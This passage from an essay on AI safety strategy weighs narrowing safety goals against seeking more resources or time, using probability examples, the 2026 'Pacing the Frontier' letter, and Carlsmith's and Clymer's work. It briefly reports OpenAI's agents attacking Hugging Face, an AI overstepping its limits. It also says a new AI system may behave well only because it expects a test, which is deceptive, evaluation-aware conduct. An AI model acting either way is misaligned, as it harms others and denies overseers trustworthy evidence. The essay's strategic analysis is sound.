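If the planners split the 10 units evenly, each task has a two-thirds chance and the plan succeeds about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). If they fund two tasks fully and drop the third, the plan's chance of success equals the chance that the third succeeds unaided, perhaps because another company or a government does the work. Narrowing makes the plan much less likely to succeed if that chance is 10 percent, but doubles its chance of success if it is 60 percent.

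With two more units of resources, split evenly, each task would have an 80 percent chance of success and the whole plan would have a 51 percent chance. If the chance of getting those units is even, the plan's overall chance is about 40 percent, the average of 51 percent with them and 30 percent without. So dropping a task is better than seeking more resources only if outsiders are more than 40 percent likely to complete that task.

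The campaign for more resources also has to use few resources itself. If it uses one of the 10 units, the planners end up with 11 units or 9, and the plan succeeds 39 or 22 percent of the time. The average is 30.5 percent, almost exactly their chance of success at the start.

These sums slightly overstate the case for narrowing, because they leave out the chance that outsiders might finish the third task even if the planners also give it some money. If the task fails only when both groups fail, and their chances are independent, dropping it beats the even split when the outsiders' chance of success is above 35 percent, rather than 30. Dropping it beats trying to raise more resources when that chance is above 47 percent, rather than 40. The planners can also do better with an uneven split than with an even one.

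| Outsiders' chance on the third task | Even split | Third task dropped | Best split | Units for the third task in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 33% | 20% | 34% | 2.5 |
| **40%** | 36% | 40% | 42% | 1.1 |
| **60%** | 39% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Under these assumptions, planners should drop the third task completely only if outsiders have at least an even chance of completing it. If the chance is lower, a partial cut is better. The general rule for choosing between narrower goals and more resources still applies, but planners cannot value the third task separately, because losing it can make the other two worthless.

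Changing how the tasks depend on each other could help more than either policy. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for plans that still work when some of their conditions fail, and gives the example of Google, which tries both to prevent misaligned goals and to limit the harm if that fails. If success at any one of the three tasks were enough, the even split would succeed 96 percent of the time. Real defences would succeed less often, because the same mistake could defeat all of them.

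### Buying time

Time is the resource that planners have recently tried hardest to increase. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

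According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow development if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. This modest request is easier to sign than a promise to stop. It may still be valuable, because governments would need some way of checking a slowdown before they could agree to one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argues that without groundwork laid in advance, companies and governments will either be unable to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI itself said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

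The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

Dario Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Altman agreed with the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an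 industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

Anthropic gained some time by delaying the training of its next model by six weeks, without needing anyone else's agreement. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls a delay like this "burning a lead" if the developer doesn't fall behind. He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, which a developer might do if it considers the risk unacceptable. A developer that drops out can still do safety research for others, but it can't stop them from building dangerous systems. In both cases, one company can give the world only a little more time.

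Whether rivals would join a slowdown depends partly on whether each thinks it would do better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

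His example needs more assumptions to give an answer. Suppose the country values a surviving world that it leads at 1, one led by its rival at r, one where neither rushed at the midpoint, (1 + r)/2, and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth 0.4r, so the country rushes too. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + r)/2, which is higher whenever r is above about 0.11. The country should match its rival's restraint unless it considers a world led by the rival almost as bad as extinction.

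Carlsmith recognises that a government may race anyway if it doubts the danger, and such doubt is a serious obstacle. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who finds the whole of *AI 2040* implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Someone who agrees with Lee has little reason to make sacrifices for more time.

Extra time also helps only if people use it well. Noahpinion, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, suggests that a slowdown could allow better alignment and stronger security around biological laboratories, but says that nobody really knows which precautions would be enough. Carlsmith adds that enforcing a slowdown could concentrate power or help authoritarian states gain ground. The AI Futures Project's plan tries to limit these dangers. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would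 let several companies and countries reach similar capabilities and, if the deal broke down, would destroy the computing power added since the deal began. Axios' *First look* (2026) reduced the proposal to slowing everything down, which leaves out most of what would make it hard to negotiate.

### Separable goals, successors and time to adjust

A state can usually give up one distant commitment and keep the value of the others. If the three tasks in the example were three equally valuable colonies, the 10 units would save two of them on average, however the government divided the money. Concentrating the money on two would save the same number on average and remove the risk of losing all three.

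Some AI safety goals are separable in this way. The UK institute could stop testing for bias without making its tests for biological weapons less accurate. The tasks involved in preventing a loss of control are more tightly connected. Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, divides them into safety progress, risk evaluation, and restraint. He compares these to a lamp that clears poisonous slime from a cave, a torch that shows where the slime is, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear. An explorer with an excellent lamp but a poor torch may still walk into the slime. However, restraint can partly make up for slow safety progress, so the three are not quite as rigidly linked as the tasks in the example.

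A narrower goal can be safe for an AI safety plan, as for a state, when a successor takes over the rest of the work. Japan could take over some of Britain's naval work in 1902 because it also feared Russia and had the ships. Clymer and Carlsmith both hope to hand some of the safety work to AI systems, which would be available in large numbers and could work fast. But a successor has to share the aims of whoever hands over the work, and alignment researchers are still trying to find out whether AI systems do. Britain could count Japan's battleships and watch how it acted towards Russia for years. A developer has much less evidence about a new kind of system, which may behave well because it expects a test.

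States also tend to have more time than AI companies. Britain rearranged its commitments over about seven years, and South Korea took more than five to replace the American aid it lost. Under Plan C, a company would have to do the equivalent within its lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months. Plan A would allow ten years. A company that expects to use up a short lead therefore needs successors and safety methods almost ready before the lead begins, which is a good argument for Clymer's emphasis on preparation.

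### Concessions and the safety threshold

A government can sometimes make its remaining commitments easier to meet by satisfying a rival, as Britain did with the United States in the Caribbean. The technical problem underlying Carlsmith's work is different because its difficulty is a fact of nature, so dropping a research goal does not make AI systems easier to align. Declining powers also worry that rivals will see a cut as a sign of weakness and become more aggressive, but a technical problem does not pose this danger to a team that drops a goal.

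Concessions can still influence the people involved. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) draw on international relations research to argue that rival states might take extreme preventive action if they thought American AI threatened them. The United States could lower that risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Patell and Guest make the comparison with states themselves, and it fits well because the hazard they describe is another government. Such reassurance might also make a US–China slowdown easier to negotiate. A slowdown would allow more time for technical work, but the work would still need to be done.

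The larger difference is that a safety goal may have a threshold. Carlsmith describes a "safety range", which covers the most powerful systems a developer can build and use safely. Suppose a developer builds a system with a capability of 60 when its safe limit is 50. Safety research that raises the limit to 58 closes most of the gap but may prevent no harm, because the system still exceeds the limit. Building a system of 50 instead would have avoided the danger without further safety research.

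This makes two kinds of narrowing very different. A developer that builds less, as in Plan A and Carlsmith's "avoiding", reduces what its safety work has to achieve, much as a state does when it gives up a security guarantee. A developer that builds the same systems but attempts less safety work, for example by quietly cutting its safety team's computing power, is more like a state that shrinks its army and keeps every ally.

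Nobody knows where the threshold is, so partial progress can be worth a lot. If the developer's safe limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, a system at 60 has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Raising the limit by 8 increases that chance to 70 percent. Greenblatt makes a similar claim about Plan A. He thinks it is unlikely to happen but would still be useful if governments carried out only part of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, doubts that the plan would work even if governments carried it out in full. He thinks people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers, and that the plan's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades governments to shut development down.
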